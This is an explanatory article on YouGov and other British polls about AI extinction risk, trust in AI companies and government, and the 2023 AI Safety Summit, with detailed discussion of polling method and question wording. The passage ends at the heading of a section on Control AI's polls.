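# YouGov's British polls on AI risk, regulation and the 2023 AI Safety Summit

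## How does YouGov poll people in Britain about AI, and who chooses the questions?

YouGov is a British polling and market research company that surveys people online. Since 2023 it has repeatedly asked people in Britain whether artificial intelligence threatens humanity, whether they trust companies and governments to manage it, and what limits they want on it. YouGov ran some of these surveys for itself. Campaign groups paid for others, most prominently Control AI, which published one set of results a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Questions that seem to be about the same fear have produced figures more than fifty percentage points apart. Knowing how YouGov finds its respondents and who decides the wording of the questions helps explain that gap.

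### From panel to published table

In *Reality Report*, Shakespeare (2026) describes co-founding YouGov in 2000 to measure opinion continuously online, whereas older pollsters ran occasional, expensive polls. YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, which any adult can sign up to join. In *A panel of real people to reflect real life*, YouGov counts more than 30 million registered members worldwide, and a methods note hosted by the Reuters Institute put the British part at over two million adults in 2021. Members earn 50 to 100 points for a short, simple survey and can eventually exchange their points for rewards.

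YouGov's *Methodology* describes how the company selects panellists for each poll, a procedure it calls active sampling. Staff first decide whose opinion they want, usually that of all adults, and look up the make-up of that group in official statistics. They then invite panellists who together match it on traits such as age, gender, education and past vote, which YouGov recorded when they joined. If more people qualify than the survey needs, the company also considers how recently each one took a survey and how reliably they answer invitations. YouGov aims for 1,000 to 2,000 people in a general survey, which takes one to five days. It then removes respondents who rushed, contradicted themselves or gave the same answer down the page.

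Some kinds of people still reply more than others, so YouGov weights the results, counting some respondents more and others less until the sample matches the population. In an earlier survey on human extinction, reported in YouGov's *Survey Results* (2022), only 145 of the 1,747 respondents lived in London, and YouGov counted them as 210, or about one and a half people each. It counted the 482 respondents aged 65 and over as 407. In Britain the company normally weights by age, gender, social class, region and education, though it left region out of a December 2023 survey on human-like AI. The population figures it weights to come from the census, official estimates and large random surveys, according to YouGov's *How we ensure our samples reflect the real world*.

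In these tables, "GB adults" are people aged 18 or over in England, Scotland and Wales, while "UK adults" also include those in Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland has just under 3% of the UK's population, so even a 20-point difference of opinion there would move the overall figure by only about half a point.

YouGov belongs to the British Polling Council, an association of polling companies. The Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires any report of a published poll to name the client, the dates, the method, the population and the sample size. Within two working days, the pollster must also post full tables, or supply them on request, with the exact questions in the order respondents saw or heard them. The Council enforces only disclosure. Complaints about loaded wording go to the Market Research Society, and the Council's *Making A Complaint* adds that members may not present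 their membership as evidence of quality.

### What the margin of error leaves out

The margin of error is the usual measure of how far a poll's result might be off because of chance in who was sampled. For a share *p* among *n* people, the standard formula at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a result near 50% among the 2,344 adults in the January 2025 poll reported in Control AI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), this gives 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,344), or about 2 percentage points. The margin for a change between two polls of that size is wider, at just under 3 points, because chance affects both results.

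Weighting widens the margin of error somewhat. YouGov quotes roughly 4 points for a sample of 1,000, where the basic formula gives 3.1, probably to allow for this. The margin widens more when a survey deliberately over-recruits small groups. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights' *UK Compass*, for which YouGov questioned 2,911 UK adults in December 2025, has a stated margin of 2.7 points, where the formula alone would give 1.8.

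All of this arithmetic assumes that chance decided who took part. A probability sample meets that assumption at the start, because researchers draw people at random from the population and nobody can volunteer. The British Social Attitudes survey, run by the research institute NatCen, draws addresses from the national postcode file. Many of the people drawn never answer. For a January 2026 poll on AI, Verian (2026) invited 5,803 members of a randomly recruited panel and got 1,427 replies. But researchers know whom they invited and can study who dropped out.

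Because YouGov's panel is opt-in, the 2-point margin depends on the assumption that volunteers, once weighted, answer as other people of the same age, sex, class, region and education would. That assumption could fail on AI, because people who join an online panel may well be more comfortable with technology than people who don't, and none of the standard weights would correct for this. YouGov concedes that weighting cannot fix traits left out of the weights. It also argues that people with internet access now hold much the same views as people without it. That is a fair answer to the concern that online polls leave out people who are offline, but it doesn't show that panellists are like other internet users, most of whom have never joined a survey panel.

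The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the United States. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three probability panels with three opt-in samples. In 2021, 29,937 US adults across the six samples answered the same questionnaire, and Pew weighted all six in the same way. It then checked the answers against 28 facts from government data on matters such as voting, health and work. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability panels by 2.6. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points on a slightly shorter list of facts. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024), which builds on Pew's study, cites later work in which estimates for some subgroups remained highly inaccurate even after further statistical correction.

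Pew traced much of the error to people who make little effort to answer truthfully and mostly tick "yes". In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. Such answers could inflate support in any poll that asks people whether they support several proposals.

How far Pew's findings apply to YouGov is less clear. Pew masked the suppliers' names, so outsiders can't tell whether YouGov was among them. YouGov's *Pew Research* cites an earlier Pew comparison as evidence that the company outperforms other opt-in panels. In the masked study, the opt-in samples also did better than the probability panels on one benchmark, turnout at the 2020 election. Pew tested factual answers, and researchers can't check opinions about AI the same way because no government register records them.

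Fraudulent respondents affected one of YouGov's own British surveys. Its 2024 survey for the Bible Society, a Christian charity, put monthly churchgoing at 12%, up from 8% in 2018, with a marked rise among the young. In 2026 YouGov re-examined the data, found enough fraudulent respondents to shift the main result by a few points, and apologised. It had not applied some of its anti-fraud checks properly. Random samples had never shown a revival in churchgoing. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) shows weekly attendance at Christian services falling from 8% of adults in 2018 to 5% in 2024 and 2025, and a January 2026 analysis by Pew Research Center had already compared the opt-in surveys with random ones and found no clear evidence of a resurgence. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, the Bible Society had repeatedly asked YouGov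 whether the method was sound, and YouGov had assured the charity that it was.

That survey was unusually exposed to fraud because it set quotas for young people by ethnic group, where genuine panellists are scarce and fraudsters expect more invitations. An ordinary national poll on AI should be less affected, and YouGov now reports that under 1% of its UK panellists fail its tests. It still seems wise to assume an uncertainty of several percentage points in these polls, and more for young people, whatever the published margin of error. An error of that size could hide a small trend but could not produce a fifty-point gap.

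### Who writes the wording

In YouGov's own surveys, the company's staff choose the subject and write the questions, which YouGov says are meant to be neutral and easy to understand. Examples include the survey behind *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published in the week of the summit, and two surveys from December 2025 about trust in AI.

YouGov's staff also write the daily questions, producing three or four on most weekdays in response to the news and publishing the results the same day. Visitors to the website can answer too and watch a live tally, but the final figures are weighted and include only invited panellists. The samples tend to be large. YouGov's *How much confidence do you have, if any, in the ability of …* (2023), on government regulation of AI, had 2,805 respondents, and *Thinking about the development of artificial intelligence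 (AI), which of the following …* (2026) had 4,668.

A commissioned poll uses the same panel, so there is no reason to think its sample is worse, but the questions are chosen differently. The client picks the subject and commonly brings draft wording, which the pollster edits or accepts. The client also decides whether to publish, and which numbers go in the headline. Under the British Polling Council's rules, a client that publishes some results may keep others private, unless those cover the same topics or cast doubt on what it released. The rules don't require anyone to disclose who drafted a question, so readers of the October 2023 poll announced in Control AI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) can learn who paid for it but have no right to know who wrote the questions.

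The wording of a question matters partly because of acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever a question proposes. If a pollster asks whether companies should have to register large training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model, someone who has never thought about it will find it easier to agree than to work out an objection. Pollsters can reduce the effect by offering two opposed statements and asking which comes closer to the respondent's view. Pew's yes-tickers also raise the level of agreement, but for a cruder reason, since many of them were hardly trying.

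Salience, or how readily an issue comes to mind unprompted, also matters. A person can sincerely say that AI might threaten humanity without having thought about it all month. Asking for someone's first thought about AI tests salience, but naming the threat and asking how concerned they are does not. YouGov's question about the causes of human extinction falls somewhere between the two. It asks people to choose up to three likely causes from a list, which prompts them to think of AI but makes them weigh it against nuclear war and other causes.

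### The events of 2023 and the surveys that followed

Much of the early polling followed the news. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI researchers and company heads, that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted by Rethink Priorities). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, replied within days that he wanted people "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this" (quoted by YouGov in *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial …*, 2023). YouGov asked people about human extinction on 31 May and 1 June, the two days after the statement appeared, according to the catalogue entry by Field (2023), *Likelihood of various human extinction events and the need for government contingency …*.

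Control AI released its first YouGov results on 25 October. The next day, Sunak gave a speech on the risks of AI, announcing a government institute to test new models and saying he would not rush to regulate. YouGov asked the panel its daily question on regulation the same day. The summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers on the risks of advanced AI, took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

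The main surveys from 2023 to 2026 are below. They do not include a 2026 exercise in which YouGov used an AI interviewer to question more than 1,200 UK adults, because those people chose to take part and YouGov does not present them as representative.

| Date of interviews | Sample | Who paid | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, repeated for the week of the summit | Not given in YouGov's article | YouGov | First thoughts about AI, optimism, trust in companies and government |
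| 31 May–1 June 2023 | 2,076 GB adults | YouGov | Likely causes of human extinction, and contingency plans |
| 18–19 October 2023 | Not given in Control AI's announcement | Control AI | Regulation, a global watchdog, a treaty on smarter-than-human AI |
| 26 October 2023 | 2,805 GB adults | YouGov (daily question) | Confidence in UK governments to regulate AI |
| 1–4 December 2023 | 2,082 GB adults | YouGov | How people and human-like or superintelligent AI would treat each other |
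| 16–17 January 2025 | 2,344 UK adults | Control AI | Superintelligence, licensing, powers for a regulator |
| 4 and 8 December 2025 | 1,287 and 1,187 UK adults | YouGov | Use of AI, trust in it, concern about a threat to humanity |
| 19 February 2026 | 4,668 GB adults | YouGov (daily question) | Views on the development of AI |

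## How many people in Britain fear that AI could end humanity?

Polls put the share anywhere from 9% to 75%. Most of that spread comes from how the questions are worded, but one question that YouGov has repeated since 2016 shows a real jump in 2023.

### The extinction-causes question

YouGov asks which threats on its list, "if any", are "the most likely to cause human extinction", and lets people pick up to three. The list in YouGov (2022) had ten named threats, including nuclear war, the bees dying out, an alien invasion and "robots / artificial intelligence".

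| | September 2016 | January 2022 | May–June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample (GB adults) | 1,581 | 1,747 | 2,076 |
| Chose nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 55% |
| Chose climate change | 31% | 42% | 38% |
| Chose a pandemic | 27% | 30% | 29% |
| Chose a meteor or asteroid | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Chose robots or AI | 5% | 7% | 17% |
| Want government contingency plans for AI | 27% | 43% | 64% |

The rise from 7% to 17% is far too large to be explained by sampling error. For a difference between two polls, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂). In this case it is 1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 / 1,747 + 0.17 × 0.83 / 2,076), or about 2 percentage points, a fifth of the actual rise. Weighting widens the margin, but by much less than a factor of five. Bias in an opt-in panel also matters less for a change than for a single figure. If YouGov's panel leans towards people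 who like technology, it presumably did so in both years, and most of the error cancels out.

The earlier rise from 5% to 7% is much less certain. The margin of error is 1.6 points, and the rise before rounding could be little more than one point.

The 2023 list of options included a zombie apocalypse, which the January 2022 list did not, according to Field, who catalogues British surveys that touch on religion (one of the options is a religious apocalypse). Only 2% chose zombies in 2016, so this change can't have made much difference to the result for AI.

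The timing of the 2023 survey is a bigger complication. YouGov ran it in the two days after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and answers to this question change with the news. When YouGov repeated the question after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the share choosing nuclear war had risen from 43% to 61% within weeks, while the shares choosing other causes, including AI, had barely changed. The third wave of the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* found that people widely recognised several risks from AI to humanity's survival, and it attributed this to publicity in the months before the interviews.

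So 17% may have been a peak. But fears that begin with a news story can last, as the fear of nuclear war did. That fear stood at 55% in 2023. YouGov asked 2,225 adults about causes of extinction again on 20 and 21 January 2025, according to Field's *Likelihood of various human extinction events*. Shawcroft's *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, an article for the anti-nuclear campaign group London CND, reported that two thirds now chose nuclear war. It gave no figure for AI, so it doesn't show whether the 2023 rise lasted too.

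Respondents could name a cause of human extinction without expecting it to happen. In January 2022, 23% said humans would never die out, but YouGov still asked them about causes. Only 9% thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime, while 79% thought it unlikely. In 2023, with AI in the headlines, YouGov (2023) still found that only 9–11% expected one in their lifetime. People's views seem to have changed more about what might end humanity than about whether it will happen in their lifetime.

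### Planning for the threat

YouGov also asks whether the government should be "developing realistic contingency plans" for each threat. In 2023, 64% supported plans for AI, up 20 points in a year by YouGov's count. Support was the same for earthquakes and volcanoes (64%) and slightly lower for meteorites (62%), but much higher for nuclear war (88%), pandemics (87%) and climate change (82%).

Support for AI plans rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed. This was the largest change YouGov found for any threat on the list. The share naming AI as a likely cause of extinction hardly moved over that period and started rising only later.

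Some of the 64% may have agreed out of habit, as people can when answering a long run of yes-or-no questions. But only 15% wanted contingency plans for an alien invasion in January 2022, so at most about 15% can have been saying yes to everything in that poll. Habitual agreement also wouldn't explain why support for planning rose by 21 points for AI from January 2022 to mid-2023, but by only 5 for meteorites and 1 for climate change.

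### Human-level AI and superintelligence

In December 2023, a month after the summit, YouGov asked 2,082 British adults about kinds of AI that were then hypothetical, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can learn and think like a human being and apply itself to any task. Of those asked, 43% thought AGI would make society worse and 26% thought it would make society better. Among over-55s, the figures were 48% and 24%. Most people (57%) expected AGI to be bad for workers, while half thought it would be good for businesses.

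People were less comfortable with the idea of more intelligent AI. For AI less intelligent than the average person, 47% were comfortable and 38% uncomfortable. The figures were 37% and 50% for AI as intelligent as the average person, and 26% and 60% for AI that was more intelligent.

YouGov then asked how a superintelligence, more capable than even the smartest humans, would treat people. Of those asked, 42% said poorly, 15% said well and 43% gave neither answer. YouGov suggested that decades of films such as *Terminator* might explain the pessimism. But respondents were no more optimistic about how people would treat a human-like AI, with 50% expecting them to treat it poorly and 15% expecting them to treat it well.

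A superintelligence could treat people poorly by ignoring them, exploiting them or killing them all. Someone expecting any of these would have given the same answer, so we can't tell from these figures how many people fear extinction.

### Three in four concerned

YouGov recorded the highest figure in December 2025, when 75% of UK adults said they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. This included 29% of adults who were very concerned and 45% who were somewhat concerned (the two figures add up to 74% because of rounding). Another 20% were not very or not at all concerned. The margin of error is about 2.5 points for each of that month's two samples.

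YouGov's article paraphrases the question without printing it. The exact wording matters because a "threat to humanity" could mean human extinction, but it might also mean mass unemployment or the spread of convincing lies.

YouGov asked about extinction itself again on 10 September 2026. *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human …* (2026) let people call this prospect "realistic" or "unrealistic". The wording is balanced and the harm is clear, but "realistic" is ambiguous. In earlier American research summarised by Rethink Priorities (2024), people's most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, and the median was about 15%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could call it unrealistic because it is small, or realistic because a 1% chance of everyone dying is worth taking seriously. A result from this question can't extend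 either of the earlier measures.

Other surveys from 2026 cover broader worries than human survival. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September after a week of public warnings about the technology. Ipsos (2026) reported record anxiety about technology in Britain the same month. In a King's College London survey of 2,000 people in the UK, 41% said they were afraid of AI and 24% agreed that it was positive for humanity. Between a quarter and a third answered "don't know" to each statement. By contrast, only about 5% fell outside the concerned and unconcerned groups in YouGov's December 2025 survey, so some of the 75% may have had no firm view.

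### Why 17% and 75% can both be right

YouGov's question about bees provides the clearest evidence that format matters this much. In January 2022, 16% of respondents chose the bees dying out as a likely cause of human extinction, while 72% of the same sample wanted the government to plan for it. For solar flares, the figures were 7% and 46%. In 2023, AI got 17% on one question and 64% on the other, a gap of 47 points within a single survey. Wanting a plan isn't the same as being worried, but people can report either one for every threat without deciding which threat is worst.

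The extinction question makes respondents decide which causes are most likely, and they can choose up to three. That limit may lower AI's share somewhat, but it can't fully explain why the share is low. The January 2022 percentages add up to 203, or about 2.4 choices for each person who gave an answer, so at least three in ten of them chose fewer than three causes. Those who did so and left AI out could have added it. They evidently didn't consider it one of the most likely causes, though they may still have found it somewhat worrying.

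YouGov found the same pattern in the US in 2023, when it asked adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Nearly half were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat), but at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans.

It is also unclear what people mean when they say they are concerned. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an online post about the American poll, objected that people may take into account how likely they think the outcome is, or may consider only how terrible it would be, in which case almost anyone could say "very". The British question has the same ambiguity, and the word "eventually" makes it even easier to agree because it sets no time limit.

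Counting only those who were "very concerned" lowers the British figure from 75% to 29%, much nearer to 17%. The remaining gap could reflect the vaguer harm, or a real increase in worry between mid-2023 and the end of 2025. The two questions differ too much to separate these explanations.

### What people say without a list

If the list makes people think of AI, fewer should mention it when there is no list. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 1,452 adults in Great Britain between 31 July and 2 August 2024, recruiting them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Instead of offering a list, it asked them to write in "three things that you think would be most likely to lead to" human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand. After weighting, they estimated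 that 9% of British adults would name AI.

Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. AI was about level with natural disasters (10%) and well behind asteroids and other cosmic events (25%). The order is close to YouGov's, except that climate change ranks above nuclear war.

Nearly everyone in this survey filled in all three spaces, whereas many of YouGov's respondents chose fewer than three options, so every cause should have scored higher here. Climate change scored 20 points higher, but AI scored 8 points lower, at 9% compared with YouGov's 17%. Rethink Priorities tentatively suggests that people may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible once they see it, or that they may think of it but worry about looking silly. Either explanation would mean that 17% overstates how readily the danger comes to mind.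 The second would also mean that 9% understates how many people believe in it.

The test is imperfect because Rethink Priorities used a different panel and set a 100-year limit. It also asked more than a year after the extinction statement, so fading publicity could account for part of the difference. Still, the Existential Risk Observatory got comparable answers to a similar open question, with about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioning AI.

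In the British results, voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party whose manifesto did not raise concerns about AI, tended to be the most likely to name AI as a threat. Rethink Priorities had no ready explanation and advised caution. One possibility it raised involves the question's format. Reform voters were much less likely to mention climate change, so many of them had an answer left for another threat. They may also take the danger from AI more seriously than other voters do.

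### Trends and headlines

The figures of 17% in 2023, 9% in 2024 and 75% in 2025 come from three different questions, so they don't form a trend. Where YouGov repeated its wording, the share choosing AI as a likely cause of extinction rose, as did support for contingency plans, while expectations of extinction within a lifetime stayed flat. Those comparisons end in mid-2023, and YouGov's article gives no earlier figure to compare with the 75%. In the United States, where YouGov has tracked concern about AI ending humanity over several years, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows it rising from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 while hardly changing among conservatives.

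The first British figure, 5% in 2016, got a light-hearted reception. Christian Today's *Why A Zombie Invasion Is More Likely Than A Religious Apocalypse* recast the answer as a "robot uprising" and listed it with zombies and aliens among the "weird and wonderful" responses.

The tone had changed by 2023, when YouGov ran a headline about a 10-point increase in the number who see AI as "a top threat to human survival". The headline was accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI ranked near the top, when it was tied with the option about bees. YouGov explained in the article that AI was far behind nuclear war. It also reported that 17% thought first of AI's apocalyptic potential when asked about AI. That figure came from a separate question, and it matches the 17% who saw AI as a top threat only by coincidence.

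In the autumn of 2026, some coverage turned to more everyday complaints. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* emphasised privacy and trust, and noted that half the public use AI every week anyway. Hale's article for the technology site TechRadar, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026), led with the finding that three in five people were not fans of the companies that make AI.

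## What did YouGov find around the Bletchley Park summit, and has trust changed since?

In the week of the summit, fewer than one in five people in Britain trusted AI companies to act responsibly, and even fewer thought governments could regulate the technology. Trust was still low in 2026 and may have fallen further. But YouGov does not appear to have published its 2023 trust questions again, and the newer questions differ enough to explain much of the apparent change.

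### The summit-week survey

YouGov ran the survey in May 2023 and repeated it for the summit. In the repeat survey, 18% of people mentioned the risk to humanity's survival when asked for their first thought about AI (17% in May), and 50% mentioned effects on everyday life, such as jobs and society (52% in May). YouGov noted that the Trades Union Congress, which represents British unions, had warned Sunak that week not to overlook "here and now" threats to people's jobs.

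More respondents were pessimistic (35%) than optimistic (16%) about the impact AI would have. Another 35% were neutral, and the remaining 14% had no view.

About half of these people (49% to 54%, depending on the question) said they had little or no understanding of what AI is and of the issues around it. Another 37% to 40% claimed a fair understanding. Only 7% claimed a "great deal" of understanding of what AI is, and 6% of the issues. Among 18–24-year-olds, 55% to 63% claimed a great or fair understanding, compared with 34% to 36% of over-65s. Americans rated themselves more highly on a very similar pair of YouGov questions. In *Artificial Intelligence poll results*, 16% claimed a great deal of understanding of what AI is and 14% of the issues.

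Only 18% of Britons thought AI companies would develop the technology responsibly, and 14% had confidence in current and future UK governments to regulate it effectively. Conservative voters (17%) were about as likely as Labour voters (13%) to have that confidence in governments. A YouGov sample usually includes a few hundred voters for each party, so the 4-point gap could be due to chance.

YouGov suggested that low expectations of companies and regulators might explain the lack of optimism. Optimists were more likely than others to trust the companies. They did so by 50% to 45%, and made up nearly half of everyone who did, despite being only 16% of the public. But optimism could also lead to trust, since people who like a technology may think better of the firms that make it. Optimism was much less closely linked to confidence in governments, as 58% of optimists lacked confidence in governments'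 ability to regulate AI.

### Had opinion stood still since May?

YouGov wrote that attitudes had "remained constant" on every question in the survey. That holds for first thoughts about AI, which moved by only one or two points. YouGov's June article reports that 68% had little or no confidence in government in May, but the summit-week article gives only the 14% who had some confidence, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

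YouGov's daily question of 26 October, *How much confidence do you have, if any* (2023), provides a rough check. It asked 2,805 adults about "the ability of current and future UK governments to effectively regulate" AI, and the answers were 2%, 11%, 43%, 30% and 14%. If these follow YouGov's usual order for such questions, from "a great deal" down to none and then "don't know", 13% had confidence and 73% had little or none. This inferred order is very probably right, because 13% is so close to the survey's 14%.

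The share with little or no confidence would then have risen by 5 points since May. Even if the May survey had only 1,000 respondents, the margin of error for the difference would be a little over 3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A better one might be the format, since people answered the daily question on its own, on the day of Sunak's speech about AI, whereas the May question was part of a longer survey. Confidence may have slipped slightly, but it was already so low that "constant" is a fair description.

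We found no YouGov question about the summit or Sunak's handling of it. On 26 October, YouGov published at least two other daily questions, one about how much the government had achieved in the past year (YouGov, 2023) and one about whether workplaces should make staff declare romantic relationships with colleagues.

### What other pollsters asked

The polling company Savanta did ask about the summit, in a survey of 2,060 people across the UK for the political news site PoliticsHome. PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit* reported that 76% thought it important for the UK to host the summit and 15% did not.

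This support was weaker than it sounds. The same respondents rated how important it was for each of seven countries to attend, and 63% said it was important even for Brazil, the lowest figure reported. The figure was 73% for China, despite objections from some Conservative MPs, and 78% for the United States. People seem to have readily called almost anything about the summit important. They were less keen on its emphasis on risk. Only 18% wanted the government to focus more on the risks of AI, while 25% wanted more focus on the opportunities and 46% wanted equal attention to both.

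Savanta's respondents, like YouGov's, were suspicious of the industry. Of them, 55% said large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, while 31% said this about the UK government and 19% said it about charities and civil society groups.

The two pollsters' results look different on other subjects. Savanta found that 39% expected AI to have a positive impact on society and the economy and 24% a negative one, almost the reverse of YouGov's balance between optimists and pessimists. Savanta also found that 91% said they knew what AI was, although only 26% felt able to explain it to someone else. This is compatible with YouGov's result, because people can recognise a term without having a fair understanding of it.

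The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published its own survey, *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, on 27 October. Deltapoll conducted the polling in nine countries, interviewing 1,090 UK adults between 9 and 13 October. In the UK, 76% agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI for safety, the joint highest share with Singapore, and 62% supported a government-backed institute to do such testing. Sunak announced his own institute about two weeks after the polling.

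On testing, Deltapoll asked people whether they agreed with an attractive proposal, which probably raised the figures. But respondents didn't agree equally with everything. Agreement with a version of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea. No more than 13% disagreed in any country polled, so many people must have taken neither side.

### Why Savanta found more trust in government

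Savanta reported that 38% trusted the government to develop policies to mitigate AI risks, nearly three times YouGov's 14%. The table shows these results alongside those of a later survey for which YouGov collected the data.

| Survey | What respondents judged | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov daily question, October 2023 | Ability of current and future UK governments to regulate AI effectively | 13% | 73% |
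| Savanta, October 2023 | Government developing policies to mitigate AI's risks | 38% | 51% |
| Savanta, October 2023 | Government ensuring the UK benefits from AI's opportunities | 40% | 48% |
| Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, December 2025 | UK government's ability to control AI | 18% | 80% |

Savanta's question was easier to answer favourably because it asked about developing a policy, which a government can do by writing one, and ministers were visibly doing so at the time. YouGov asked whether governments could regulate "effectively", which requires the policy to work. Its question also included future governments, so a respondent who trusted Sunak but not Labour, or the reverse, had a reason to say no.

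The answer scale probably mattered too. In YouGov's daily question, the most common answer, at 43%, was apparently "not very much" confidence. Some of these people had mild doubts and might have chosen "trust" if asked to pick a side. But more than half of them would have had to do so to raise the figure from 13% to 38%, so the scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Don't-knows can't explain the gap either, since about one in ten people took neither side in each of the Savanta and YouGov polls.

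The pollsters also surveyed different respondents, which can shift results by several points. The 18% in December 2025 fits either explanation, because that survey asked about ability, as YouGov had, and used YouGov's panel. Nobody appears to have tested both wordings on the same sample, which would show how much wording and sample each contributed.

### Which polls reached the media

Leaving aside the poll that Control AI paid for, no national newspaper or broadcaster is known to have used YouGov's trust figures in summit week. Journalists had plenty of other sources, including the government's Deltapoll survey and *Public awareness, opinions and expectations about artificial intelligence* (2023), the first results from a new tracker, which official statisticians published on 30 October.

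PoliticsHome, which had commissioned the poll, ran a headline saying that the public supported the summit but thought "Big Tech" had too much influence. The claim about Big Tech was better supported than the claim about the summit, given how readily respondents called things important.

Hayward's *Voters don’t share Rishi Sunak’s easy-going approach to AI*, in the left-leaning political magazine the New Statesman, reported a Survation poll for Luminate, a philanthropic foundation. In the poll, 71% wanted technology companies to "prioritise quality and safety, even if it takes longer", while 12% preferred rapid innovation "even if it involves taking risks". Offering two opposed options limits people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given, but a delay may sound milder than a risk, which would favour the cautious answer.

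Hayward argued that Labour's call for tougher regulation suited the public mood better than Sunak's reluctance to rush. The Survation result supports the claim that people wanted companies to be cautious, but it doesn't show that they expected a Labour government to ensure this. YouGov's figures give some reason to doubt that they did, since only 13% of Labour's own voters had confidence in UK governments to regulate AI, even though the question covered future governments.

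Accounts of the wider coverage conflict. YouGov described the media in summit week as full of warnings about humanity's future. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, an article for the think tank Institute for Government, Gill wrote afterwards that driverless cars and possible cancer cures had dominated prime-time news. Gill judged the summit a success for Sunak but doubted that many voters would notice it. If few did, a question about Sunak's handling of the summit might mostly have measured what people already thought of him.

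### Trust since the summit

The closest later measure of trust in government is the December 2025 survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights. In that survey, 48% of respondents trusted the government's ability to control AI "not at all", and another 31% "not too much". In October 2023, only 30% had apparently chosen the bottom answer to YouGov's question about regulating AI. Opinion may have hardened, but controlling AI is also harder than regulating it. The share giving neither a positive nor a negative answer fell from 14% to about 2%, which suggests that the later survey made it harder to say "don't know". The share expressing some trust was, if anything, slightly higher than in 2023.

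Some of this distrust has little to do with AI. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights cite research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, that put distrust of government in general at 59%. Their own figure for AI was 80%, so people seem to distrust the government more on AI than in general, though the two questions again differ. Ethnic minority respondents were more likely to trust the government on AI (31%) than White British respondents (16%).

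Polls on AI companies can show a trend only if YouGov kept its wording. In January 2025, *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies* (2025) asked 5,697 adults about firms that create AI models. The answers were 3%, 15%, 30%, 24%, 16% and 11%. If they run from "very favourable" through a neutral middle to "very unfavourable", with "don't know" last, 18% were favourable and 40% unfavourable.

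YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms by autumn 2026, and Hale put the share who were not fans at three in five. If YouGov asked the same question in January 2025 and autumn 2026, unfavourable views rose by about 20 points, far more than chance could explain. But if the 2026 question had no neutral option, opinion may not have changed at all. If the 30% who were neutral in January 2025 had been forced to choose and had divided as everyone else did, the unfavourable share would have been about 61%, almost exactly the later figure. YouGov found tobacco and gambling companies far more unpopular than AI firms in 2026.

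Disliking a company is also different from distrusting it. YouGov's daily question of 25 September 2026, *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026), came closer to measuring trust. It asked about AI companies' ability to control their models and prevent people from using them to hack confidential data. The 2023 survey had asked whether companies would develop AI responsibly, which is partly a judgement of their motives. Someone could think a company means well and still doubt that it can stop people from using its models to hack, so the two results don't form a trend.

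YouGov has also asked people directly whether their trust in AI itself, rather than in the companies, has changed. In December 2025, 20% said it had increased over the past year, 24% said it had decreased and half said it had stayed the same. A third of 18–24-year-olds said they had become more trusting, compared with 11% of people aged 55 and over. These answers don't suggest that trust has collapsed, though they rely on people remembering how they felt a year earlier.

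The best comparison across the whole period comes from Deltapoll, which surveyed 2,055 UK adults in June 2026. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), the share who saw more risks than benefits in AI was 52%, up from 48% in October 2023, while the share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. The earlier figures probably come from the government's summit survey. Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026), who wrote the report, conclude that attitudes have become more negative. With samples the size of Deltapoll's, the margin of error for each change is just under 4 points before allowing for weighting, so the decline is probably real but small.

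## Do people in Britain want AI regulated, slowed or banned?

British polls consistently find large majorities for regulating AI, and smaller majorities, about 60%, for slowing it down or banning AI smarter than humans. But most of the questions didn't mention any drawbacks to these policies. When the research company Public First told people in 2024 that caution might let China take the lead, only 43% still preferred caution.

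### Control AI's two polls

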